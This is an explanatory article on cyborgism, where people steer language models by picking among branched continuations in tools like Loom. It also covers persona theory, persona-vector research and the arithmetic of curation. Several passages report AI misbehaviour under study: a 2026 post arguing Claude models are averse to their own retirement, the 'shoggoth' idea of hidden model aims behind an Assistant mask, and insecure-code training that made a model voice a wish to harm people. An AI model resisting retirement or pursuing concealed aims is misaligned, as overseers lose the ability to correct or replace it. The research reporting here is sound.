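# Cyborgism: Using Language Models as Extensions of Human Thinking

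## What cyborgism is and where it came from

In cyborgism, a person uses a language model, a program that produces text, as an extension of their own thinking and supplies all the goals and direction. Suppose two researchers want to know how a plan for making AI safe might fail. One types the question into a chatbot, gets back a finished list of objections and checks it. Only the other is practising cyborgism. She writes half a paragraph in a document and has the model produce eight different endings. She discards seven, rewrites a clause in the one she keeps, types the opening words of the next paragraph and has the model continue again. After an hour, the model has written most of the words on her page, but she has chosen or altered every paragraph.

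The name comes from *Cyborgism*, a proposal that Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus posted in February 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI safety readership. They credit the word to Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company where several people helped develop the idea. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, without also speeding up the development of autonomous AI. OpenAI had recently published a plan that relied on handing alignment research over to automated assistants, and Kees and janus wanted to propose another strategy.

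They define a cyborg as someone who operates a model through specialised tools, has a deep feel for how it behaves, and can predict to some degree what it will produce. Frequent use is not enough. Someone who accepts whatever a writing app suggests does not qualify, however much text the app contributes.

The word has two other senses that are easily confused with this one. In ordinary speech a cyborg is a person with machinery in the body, whereas cyborgism needs only a keyboard and a screen. Some people in the community use "hard cyborgism" for work with virtual-reality headsets, speech systems and brain–computer interfaces, and Kees and janus put recordings of brain activity at the far end of a list they label extremely speculative. Later in 2023, management researchers began to call office workers "cyborgs" if they mixed their own effort with a model's throughout a task, and "centaurs"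 if they split the task into a human share and a machine share. This usage doesn't require the person to supply all the direction, and it has no connection with alignment.

### How a language model produces text

The case for cyborgism depends on how language models generate text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

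A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If a token has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*). When two tokens' scores differ by two points, the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, about 55 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a primer for newcomers by Kees and two writers who go by ukc10014 and Jozdien, recommends temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1. Users say that above 1.5 the output is gibberish for most purposes.

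The context is all the text available to the model in a given round. It has a maximum length, and text outside it has no effect on the next token. Models of the GPT-3 generation (GPT-3 is the 2020 OpenAI model on which janus developed the method) do not explicitly distinguish between words the person typed and words the model produced. Leaving a clumsy sentence in the context therefore makes further clumsy sentences more likely, because documents that contain bad writing tend to contain more of it. A person can also change what comes next just by deleting the clumsy sentence.

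A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, typically a large part of the public internet. This training does not reward helpful answers, so a base model given a question may answer it, add more questions, or produce a forum user's complaint about people who do not search before posting. Janus calls such a model a simulator, meaning a system that can play many different characters but is not itself any of them.

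To make a tuned model such as ChatGPT, a company trains a base model further on sample conversations, or rewards it for the answers that human raters prefer. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Whoever deploys a tuned model usually adds a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation to set how the model behaves. Developers can then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it act over many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

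Kees and janus accept that tuning has its uses, but they think a cyborg loses too much by it, because someone who works by choosing among alternatives needs them to differ. A tuned model tends to give nearly the same answer each time, which is known as mode collapse, and it leans towards a single character, the helpful assistant.

### Faults recast as strengths

The base models of early 2023 were poor research assistants. Kees and janus give four reasons, and argue that each reflects a property that becomes useful once a person provides the direction the model lacks.

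A base model has no goal of its own, and a small change in the prompt can send its text in a very different direction. This is a serious defect in a system meant to finish a job unsupervised, but it lets someone steering by hand redirect the text easily. An agent is harder to steer because its preferences keep pulling the work back towards its own ends.

The model also loses track of long documents, partly because its context is limited. But a person can clear the context and have the model approach a problem with no trace of the last attempt. People find that very hard to do with their own minds, which is one reason they get stuck. A person can also save a context that has led to good work and reuse it, which isn't possible with a productive state of mind.

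A base model can't determine today's date or who is supposed to be writing unless the context contains that information. It can therefore write in the manner of almost anyone, and it will continue from an impossible premise more readily than ChatGPT did at the time.

The last fault is uneven quality. A company that serves millions of people needs its worst answers to be tolerable, but a writer who keeps one passage in ten cares about the best. Suppose that on a ten-point scale a base model's paragraphs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a tuned model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reader who takes the first paragraph does better on average with the tuned model. But if quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten samples is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a reader who always picks the best of ten can expect about 8.1 from the base model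 and 6.8 from the tuned one.

All of that gain depends on recognising the best paragraph. A reader who picks at random is back at 5. *The Compleat Cybornaut* notes that the less a user knows about a subject, the harder it is to write a good opening prompt, spot invented facts and ask the right follow-up. The primer also distinguishes kinds of writing by how much variation they can tolerate. A story can take an unplanned turn and still be good, but one false claim may spoil a scientific paper. The false claim also makes further bad text more likely, since it is now part of the context. This is awkward for a method intended to advance research. The primer considers moral philosophy as a possible middle case, a field loose enough for a range of tentative answers to be useful.

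Kees and janus concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and the main anecdote describes only modest benefits. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus writes that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was too weak. The benefits janus claims are mostly indirect: a better understanding of how such models work, and practice in steering them that should carry over to stronger ones.

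### The cyborg compared with agents, genies and oracles

Kees and janus contrast cyborgs with three kinds of AI described by the blogger Scott Alexander. An agent has a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, and pursues it without further instruction. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle answers a question, such as how best to stop global warming, and then waits for another. Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished list of objections is using it as an oracle.

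A person gives an agent a goal, a genie an order or an oracle a question and gets back a result. The choices in between happen inside the machine, whereas a cyborg makes them personally. In Loom, an interface that shows a model's alternative continuations as a tree, janus usually made a new choice at least once a paragraph. Kees and janus's criterion is that "the human is the only one steering". They consider work on genies and oracles nearly as risky as work on agents, because all three need much the same abilities.

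The criterion is stricter than it looks. A reader who admired the proposal objected in the comments that the criterion is false if taken without conditions, because the model also does some steering each time it extends the text. Kees and janus partly answer this in their account of base models, which they say predict text and never push it towards a preferred outcome. That answer does not cover tuned models, whose training gives them consistent tendencies.

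### Older ideas of extended thinking

The idea of using computers as partners in thinking is much older than language models. The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, which included finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable units. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people and computers share such work in close partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work. Licklider expected machines to surpass the brain at most of its tasks eventually, but thought that until then the main intellectual advances would come from people and computers working together. He guessed that this partnership would be in use for 15 years,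 but added that it might be 10 or 500.

In cyborgism, as in Licklider's division of labour, the person sets the goals and judges the results. The machine's role is different, because a base model is bad at careful clerical work and good at generating hypotheses, which Licklider had reserved for people. He did hope that computers would one day reveal "unexpected turns in the solution" while a person was still working out what the problem was, which is the closest his paper comes to what janus did with GPT-3.

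In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, shifted attention from the machine to the person using it. He treated the thinker as one part of a system he called H-LAM/T, a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He argued that any amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system and that a change to one part spreads to the others. As an example, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy lines out of old drafts. He expected that writers who could quickly build a new draft from pieces of earlier ones would start to think differently, because they could write down ideas in any order and sort them afterwards. The plan in *Cyborgism* likewise combines better tools for handling text with researchers trained to use them. Kees and janus also note that the person and the AI together function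 as an agent even though the AI alone does not.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether such a system might literally be a mind. They defend active externalism, the view that parts of the environment can belong to a person's thinking when they play an active role in driving it. The philosopher Brie Gertler summarises their argument in two parts. The first concerns processing, and holds that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of that person's cognitive machinery. The second concerns beliefs, and uses the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook what other people would remember. If Otto looks up a museum's address as readily as Inga, a woman with a normal memory, recalls it, then on this view he already believed it before he looked, and the belief was in the notebook.

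Otto's notebook is a poor comparison for cyborgism. It counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts its contents automatically, but a cyborg who trusted a model's output automatically would no longer be steering the model. A calculator whose user checks the results is a better comparison.

### From base models to tuned assistants

Janus came to the method by playing AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was the only way for the public to use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Janus spent hours a day regenerating and trimming the game's output until the stories were coherent. This lasted about six months and led to Loom. By 2023, two training programmes for new safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, had projects on cyborgism.

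Janus worked almost exclusively with base models, but *The Compleat Cybornaut*, published three months after the founding proposal, suggests using both kinds of model: a base model to open up many lines of thought, and a tuned model, which has better logic and recall, to pursue the promising ones. OpenAI sold GPT-4 to the public only in tuned form, so most people who wanted to think with the strongest models had to do it through an assistant.

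The people who started cyborgism have also changed their focus. In 2025 janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs, a San Francisco nonprofit that observes how language models behave in long, open-ended conversations. It builds Arc, a platform for branching group chats with several models, including retired ones. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) describes the wider community, known as "the borgs" or, less kindly, "LLM whisperers". Its members take models' reports about their own inner states seriously, and critics accuse them of confirmation bias for doing so. Members also campaigned to keep Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a tuned model, in service. When Anthropic restricted access to it, Antra Tessera published an analysis of what running it on a smaller scale would involve.

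In November 2026, Starlight went further in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, writing on the lab's behalf but without its founders' review. Starlight argued that many Claude models are averse to their own retirement and that retiring them disrespects them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 definition, in which cyborgism used models that supposedly had no preferences so that only the person's preferences would guide the work. If the borgs are right about Claude, anyone who writes with it is working with a model that has its own preferences.

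Other people have continued working on the tools. Posts filed under LessWrong's *Cyborgism* tag include *Pantheon Interface* (2024), by Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, a series by Sahil that includes a philosophy of interface design, and a more recent post, *Autostructures*, by Kuil. The move to tuned models changed how everyday writers steer the output. Ten samples from a tuned model may differ only in wording, so writers have to rely less on choosing between samples and more on what they put into the context beforehand: a character to write as, background, rules and examples.

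## How a prompt brings out a persona

A writer can change who seems to be answering a question by changing only the text before it. If she types "Will it be safe to go out tomorrow?" at the end of a trawler skipper's diary, a base model will probably write about wind and tides. If she types it at the end of a leaflet for patients leaving hospital, the model will probably write about stitches and rest. The two continuations express different personas, meaning characters with their own knowledge, manner and aims.

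This sensitivity comes from training on prediction. The words so far are often almost the only clues to who wrote a training document, and a model that uses them predicts better. Someone who writes a prompt gives the model the same kind of clues.

### The odds on each persona

One way to describe the effect is to treat the model's prediction as a weighted average over all the personas that might be writing:

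P(next | context) = sum over personas *k* of P(*k* | context) × P(next | *k*, context)

The left-hand side is the probability of a particular next token, given the text so far. P(*k* | context) is the probability that persona *k* is writing, given that text, and P(next | *k*, context) is the probability that persona *k* would continue with that token. Multiplying the two for each persona and adding up the results gives the left-hand side.

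An old sea captain might continue the sentence "The best teacher is" with "hunger" 10 per cent of the time, and a chatbot's default assistant 0.1 per cent of the time. If these are the only two personas and the odds on the captain are 1 to 1,000, "hunger" has a probability of about 0.11 per cent, nearly all of it from the assistant. At even odds, the probability is about 5 per cent.

The writer has to supply evidence to bring the captain up to even odds. By Bayes' rule, each new sentence multiplies the captain's odds by the ratio of its probability under the captain to its probability under the assistant. A sentence that is twice as likely in the captain's text as in the assistant's therefore doubles his odds. Ten independent sentences of that strength multiply the odds by 2^10 = 1,024, which turns 1 to 1,000 into roughly even odds. Five independent sentences that are each four times as likely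 in his text have the same effect, since 4^5 is also 1,024. A prompt made of distinctive sentences can therefore be shorter, which is part of the reason for making prompts out of rare words.

The captain's probability rises mostly in the later sentences. After five of the 2-to-1 sentences it is only 3 per cent, but it reaches 20 per cent after eight, 51 after ten, 80 after twelve and 97 after fifteen. A writer who gives up after five sentences could easily conclude that the prompt does nothing.

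The model's own words also count as evidence, because they become part of the context. If the odds that the captain is speaking are even and the model samples "hunger", a word he is 100 times as likely to use, the odds that he is speaking rise to 100 to 1. The first few words of a reply can therefore determine the persona for the rest of it, so a writer who dislikes the voice does best to stop the reply early.

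Treating clues as independent is an idealisation. Ten sentences that all mention salt spray mostly repeat one clue, so the later ones should count for less. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how evidence for a persona builds up. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small tuned model, and five personas, including a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. They filled the context with up to 128 examples. Each example asked whether the model would say a given statement, then gave the persona's answer as if the model had written it. The answer was yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so repeating one word would not help. They then recorded the probability of the persona's answer to a new question.

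They also varied the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Adding a fixed set of numbers to these, a technique called activation steering, can push the output towards a trait. The researchers fitted the results with one equation:

log odds on the persona = *b* + *a* × *m* + *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, *a* is its effect per unit, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* is the weight of the evidence they carry. The exponent contains a discount, *α*, because earlier work had found that each further example adds less than the one before. As examples were added, the probability of the persona's answers rose slowly at first, then very quickly around the halfway point, and then levelled off. The equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on steering strengths left out of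 the fitting. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than its alternative, with a correlation of 0.97.

The discount makes distinctive sentences even more valuable. If the exponent were one half, an illustrative figure, the captain would need about 100 sentences of the 2-to-1 kind to reach even odds, but only about 25 of the 4-to-1 kind. The study does not establish the exponent for a prose character sketch, because it used only yes-or-no answers as evidence and considered only a choice between one persona and everything else. The equation also describes average behaviour better than it describes single replies.

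### Janus's simulator theory

Almost any predictor can be described as a weighted average of personas if the personas are chosen to suit, so the description reveals little about the model itself. In *Simulators* (2022), janus made a bolder claim about what the model is. Most earlier theory about AI safety assumed an agent with a goal, and janus found that this described GPT-3 badly. One prompt would produce a character who planned and persuaded, another would produce a character with the opposite aims, and either could vanish when the scene changed. Janus therefore called the model a simulator, and the characters and situations in its text simulacra.

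The main comparison is between GPT-3 and the laws of physics. A student taking an exam obeys those laws, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student rather than to physics. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows how one simulated character handled the question, and a different prompt might set up a character who does better.

Another of Janus's claims, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own capability. A better predictor doesn't necessarily simulate smarter characters, because it also has to predict foolish ones accurately. When someone uses a base model for research, even an excellent model is likely to produce a mediocre continuation if the context reads like the work of a mediocre researcher.

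The writer Gwern remarked that long use of GPT leads people to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus saw no evidence for such an agent behind the roles. An agent that valued accurate prediction ought to steer towards text that is easy to predict, and to resist shutdown. GPT's training gives it no incentive to do either, because the model generates no text during training and so is not rewarded for the consequences of its predictions. The argument applies only to models trained purely on prediction, and janus leaves open whether a real network trained this way becomes the simulator that the training optimizes for.

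Critics have objected to the word "simulator" more than to the observations behind it. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that a system can be very good at predicting text and very bad at generating plausible text. It also argues that a model's predictions usually cover a wide range of people who might have written the passage, whereas "simulation" suggests one particular scene playing out. A common example of the difference is a web page that prints a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page could easily choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting the page from left to right would have to factorise the number, which is hard, and retracing the maker's steps would not help.

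In the comments on that essay, someone who worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series on the safety of such systems, wrote that similar reasons had led them to prefer "predictor". That word assumes less, since it commits its user only to the left-hand side of the formula and not to any account of how the model arrives at it. But it also drops the distinction that people writing prompts rely on most, between the model and the character. Another commenter doubted that changing the word would prevent much confusion, because generative models are themselves confusing.

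The philosophy paper *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts realists, who hold that the model has the persona's mental states, with simulationists, who hold that it simulates the persona. The paper defends a third position, that personas are fictional characters generated by the model, and argues that this explains the same data with fewer assumptions. If all three positions do explain the same data, a writer can choose a prompt without deciding between them.

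### The persona selection model

A base model may take on a new persona with each document, while a chatbot nearly always answers as the same one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an account of how this happens, which they say builds on work by janus and others. During pre-training, when a model is trained only to predict text, it learns to simulate many personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training, which turns the base model into a tuned one, then refines a single character, the Assistant, whose lines fill the model's side of the conversation. In terms of the formula, post-training makes P(Assistant | context) very high whenever the context looks like a chat, and it also changes what the Assistant would say.

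Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure roleplay. *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot was trained on text about fictional robots but had no examples of the character it was supposed to play. Later models have had plenty of text about chatbots to learn from.

The Assistant is a strong default only when the context resembles a conversation. Some of the evidence for this comes from removing the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued with lines of code instead of a poem, as if the request were an entry in a programmer's notebook file.

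Other evidence comes from cases where training a model on one behavior unexpectedly changes others. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give a particular answer, and predict that training on that answer makes the Assistant more like that character. When researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Training another model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people.

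A LessWrong commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most bad code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory could also have accounted for a model that stayed friendly after the code training. The reply was that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the proper comparison is with the same model before the training. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance, a reasonable demand that examples collected afterward do not meet.

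### Personas inside the model

Measuring a model's activations tests the theory more directly. Much of this work uses a method that Chen and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The researcher has a model answer questions under a prompt that brings out a trait, such as sycophancy, and then under one that suppresses it. The trait's persona vector is the average of the activations over the first set of answers minus the average over the second. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits studied as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up).

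Marks and colleagues highlight the finding that system prompts, examples in the context and further training all shift the model along the same vectors. This is what we would expect if a prompt temporarily selects from the same set of characters that post-training selects from more permanently.

If the stock of personas comes from pre-training, persona vectors should exist before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Because a base model isn't trained to obey a system prompt, they described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text with what Alex would do.

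The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Vectors from early in pre-training still strengthened their traits when added to the finished, tuned model. The researchers conclude that post-training mostly strengthens or weakens existing personas. However, those personas may not have been fully formed early on, since the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Traits also developed at different times, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

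In the study, the researchers treat a persona as a disposition to behave in a certain way, and say the field has no precise definition. Manifund's *Belief state geometry of language model personas* is a proposal for funding to develop a formal one. A trait such as rudeness is also much less than a whole character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*. Three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that passed this check, then looked for the main ways the roles differed.

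The dimension along which the roles differed most was similar in all three models. Roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default Assistant was 3 per cent of the way in from one end. It was somewhere in the middle on the next nine dimensions. Lu and colleagues then defined the "Assistant Axis" as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the fully played roles.

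The researchers also checked whether the axis exists before post-training. They gave base versions of Gemma and Llama openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the Assistant end. The continuations described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model well, since the Assistant seems to be built largely from helpful professionals who were already in the training text.

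It also explains why the most common kind of persona prompt can disappoint. Lu and colleagues gave models 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and researcher, and asked them who they were. The models typically took on the job but still identified as the Assistant. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. It claimed to have been born in São Paulo only when the researchers steered it away from the Assistant. "You are an economist" evidently does little to move a model away from the Assistant persona, which could do an economist's work anyway. These results don't show whether such prompts make answers more accurate.

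### Persona drift

A persona can also change when nobody intends it to. Lu and colleagues call a model's slide from its usual character into uncharacteristic behaviour "persona drift". To study it, they had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models they tested had no system prompt. All three stayed within the Assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened whichever system played the user.

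The researchers then analysed 15,000 user messages to find out what moved the model along the axis. The content of the latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for editing, checklists and technical explanations kept the model close to the Assistant. Emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, could also do this, even though writing sessions as a whole stayed close to the Assistant.

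This result fits poorly with the idea that evidence just accumulates sentence by sentence, because then the whole conversation should matter. But the latest message depends on what came before it, so the two influences are hard to separate. The experiment also measured distance from the Assistant, not how well a persona set up by a long prompt persists. Still, it gives writers reason to suspect that a character introduced at the start of a session will need support from later messages.

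### What a prompt leaves in place

If a tuned model were only a predictor with one very likely character, text outside that character's lines should show no trace of its preferences. Marks and colleagues tested this by writing a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, then having the model finish the message, including the result of the toss. In one version, heads led to a probability puzzle, which the model tends to favour, and tails led to a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The effect held across 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model assigned roughly equal probabilities to heads and tails.

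Marks and colleagues describe several ways to explain this. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, is that the model has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The "operating system" view is that the model has no aims of its own, and that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything else it writes. A "router" view, which lies between them, is that a simple mechanism shaped by post-training selects which persona appears and may in effect pursue a goal that no persona has. They don't claim to know which view is right, or how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. They expect that much more post-training could weaken their theory, but they had not noticed its predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

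Others think the separation between model and character is already misleading. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that reinforcement learning gradually erodes the distinction between the Assistant and the model. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives a different reason for treating the Assistant as more than just another role. A simulated John F. Kennedy that tries to telephone his wife or sign a cheque will soon find that the world does not respond as it would have to the real Kennedy. An Assistant described as a program that answers messages does not run into this mismatch.

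The coin test matters to cyborgism whichever explanation is right, because the model was completing the user's words, much as it does when a writer has a tuned model continue her paragraph. She can change the voice with a prompt, but the model's preferences from post-training may still affect the direction the paragraph takes.

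## Steering by generating many continuations and choosing among them

A prompt changes what a model is likely to write next, but the sentence that appears still depends on chance. A writer can gain more control by generating several continuations of the same text, keeping the one she likes and going on from there. Janus built Loom to make this quick.

### One round in Loom

Suppose a writer is working on a story about a lighthouse keeper who has stopped answering the radio. She types two paragraphs and asks for eight continuations of about 80 words each. The software sends the model the same text eight times, and the continuations soon diverge because each token is sampled at random. In one, the keeper has gone blind, and in another, a supply boat finds the lamp burning and the door bolted from the outside. She chooses the one with the bolted door, cuts its weak last sentence, changes one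 adjective, types "The bolt was" and asks for eight more continuations.

Loom saves every continuation as a branch of a tree, including the seven she passed over, so she can go back to the blind keeper a week later. The model receives only the text on her current branch, so only the continuations she keeps affect what comes next. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes this influence as implicit conditioning. If she keeps the driest passage each time, most of the continuations the model generates will eventually be dry.

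Janus arrived at the design out of frustration with AI Dungeon. The game's first answer was usually far worse than the best of several, but every retry took about 15 seconds and the game couldn't store alternatives. Janus wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The app's name came from the stories. When a character mentioned a "Loom of Time", janus started a new branch and nudged another character into asking about it. Further down, one continuation contained an operating manual for the device. In *Cyborgism*, janus recalls steering towards some revelation about such an interface, but not expecting a manual.

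*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early interface of this kind and discusses where to branch. Branching after a fixed number of tokens works badly because the model sometimes assigns more than 99 per cent of the probability to one token, and any alternative is then likely to be nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell proposed branching where the probability is spread over several tokens.

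Reynolds and McDonell's five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages, and three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. But when the interface made it easy to generate text and hard to change it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. In response, Reynolds and McDonell made editing easier and added notes kept outside the tree and ways to join two branches into one. Five testers are too few to show how common the problem is, but it is serious for cyborgism because someone who only picks the least bad option does little to steer the model.

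Later versions kept the editing tools. socketteer's *loom*, whose code is public, lets a writer split a passage at any point, merge it with the one before, or replace a single token with another to which the model gave a high probability. cosmicoptima's *loom(sidian)* is an easier-to-use version that runs inside Obsidian, a note-taking program.

### How many continuations, and how long

Janus calls the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing candidates at random and discarding those that fail a test. Here the test is whether janus is satisfied, so the number of continuations averages under 5 but exceeds 100 in difficult places. Janus's largest tree of continuations has about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch has about 300.

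Janus types very little along the way, often half a sentence or a single word. One reason is that janus finds many of the texts' styles hard to write by hand. Another is that choosing can control anything that differs between the continuations, including their quality, who is behind a door, and the direction of an argument. For work on alignment, janus would put an idea into a story, an instruction manual or a thread of forum comments and then explore what followed from it.

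The team at AI Safety Camp in 2023 worked mainly with code-davinci-002, a base model of the GPT-3 family. One approach was to generate 5 to 10 continuations at each of the first few branch points, when the direction of the text was still open, and fewer than 3 after that. If a promising thread became dull, they could raise the temperature or generate more continuations. Longer continuations took more time to read but sometimes developed an idea further. They also required less processing per word, because the model had to process the whole context again for every request. With a context of 2,000 tokens, generating 500 tokens in one request means processing 2,000 tokens of context, while generating them in ten successive requests of 50 tokens means processing more than 20,000.

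### How much a choice can steer

A choice among eight options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Forty such choices carry at most 120 bits. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on Gwern's website, makes a similar estimate for an image made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four add less than 20 bits, and the whole process, including the written prompt and the style settings, adds less than 65. The essay treats its figures as upper bounds because predictable choices carry less information. If seven of the eight continuations are gibberish, anyone would keep the eighth, so the choice reflects almost nothing of the writer's intentions.

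A different calculation compares the chosen text with what the model would have written unaided. Suppose the writer always keeps the best of *N* continuations by some consistent standard. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's possible continuations that a given one beats. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *N* lands at *u* with density

*N* × *u*^(*N*−1)

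because any of the *N* could be the winner and the other *N* − 1 must all fall below it. This is also the factor by which choosing changes the probability of a continuation of that rank. With eight options, the very best continuations become eight times as likely to appear, which is where the figure of 3 bits comes from. Those ranked at 0.74 are about as likely as before, and average ones become 16 times rarer.

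Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the continuations the writer keeps gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

For *N* = 8 this is 1.2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), or 1.7 bits. Forty choices therefore shift the text by about 70 bits on average, well below the ceiling of 120.

The table also shows the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations above the model's average, assuming quality follows a bell curve. The last column assumes the writer's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality.

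| Continuations | Most a choice can carry (bits) | Average shift (bits) | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Going from 10 continuations to 100 means ten times as much reading for about one more standard deviation of quality. Choosing more often is a much better use of the same effort. Someone who reads eight complete stories of 40 paragraphs and keeps one has read 320 paragraphs and made a single 3-bit choice. If she reads eight versions of each paragraph instead, she still reads 320 paragraphs but makes 40 such choices. This is a good reason for janus's habit of branching at least once a paragraph. But the best next paragraph may not lead to a good story, and then she needs the tree to return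 to an earlier branch.

If English prose contains about one bit per character, a common rough estimate, then forty paragraphs of 500 characters hold about 20,000 bits. The 120 bits from the writer's choices are less than 1 per cent of that, so almost all the detail comes from the model and from chance. Janus similarly noticed that curation could fix any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once.

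By the same estimate, typing 20 words contributes about 120 bits. Janus's half-sentences may therefore influence the text more than the choices around them. Choosing, however, gives the writer access to sentences that they can recognise as good but could not have written.

The tally for a finished text also leaves out the branches the writer explored and abandoned. A writer may reach an ending through 4 bits of choice but select it from a hundred endings across the tree, which takes about 6.6 bits. This matters when people offer curated text as evidence of what a model can do. Code-davinci-002 wrote most of *language ex machina*, an essay on natural language as executable code, starting from little more than a heading. A person curated it in Loom and made occasional small edits. A reader who doesn't know how many continuations that person discarded can't tell from the essay how well the model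 writes alone.

### A reader who misjudges

The last column of the table assumes that ratings and true quality both follow bell curves. If their correlation is *r*, the expected gain is *r* times what a perfect judge would get from the same number of continuations. At a correlation of 0.5, picking from ten yields 0.77 standard deviations, less than the 0.85 that a perfect judge gets from three. For a story, true quality could mean the writer's own opinion a week later, and her ratings at midnight probably match it only loosely.

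Poor judgement hurts most with a base model, because the base model's advantage is its variety. In the earlier comparison of two models, a perfect judge choosing from ten paragraphs gets 8.1 out of 10 from the base model and 6.8 from the tuned one. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual quality, the scores fall to 6.5 and 6.4. Below a correlation of about 0.43, the tuned model gives better results.

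### What mode collapse takes away

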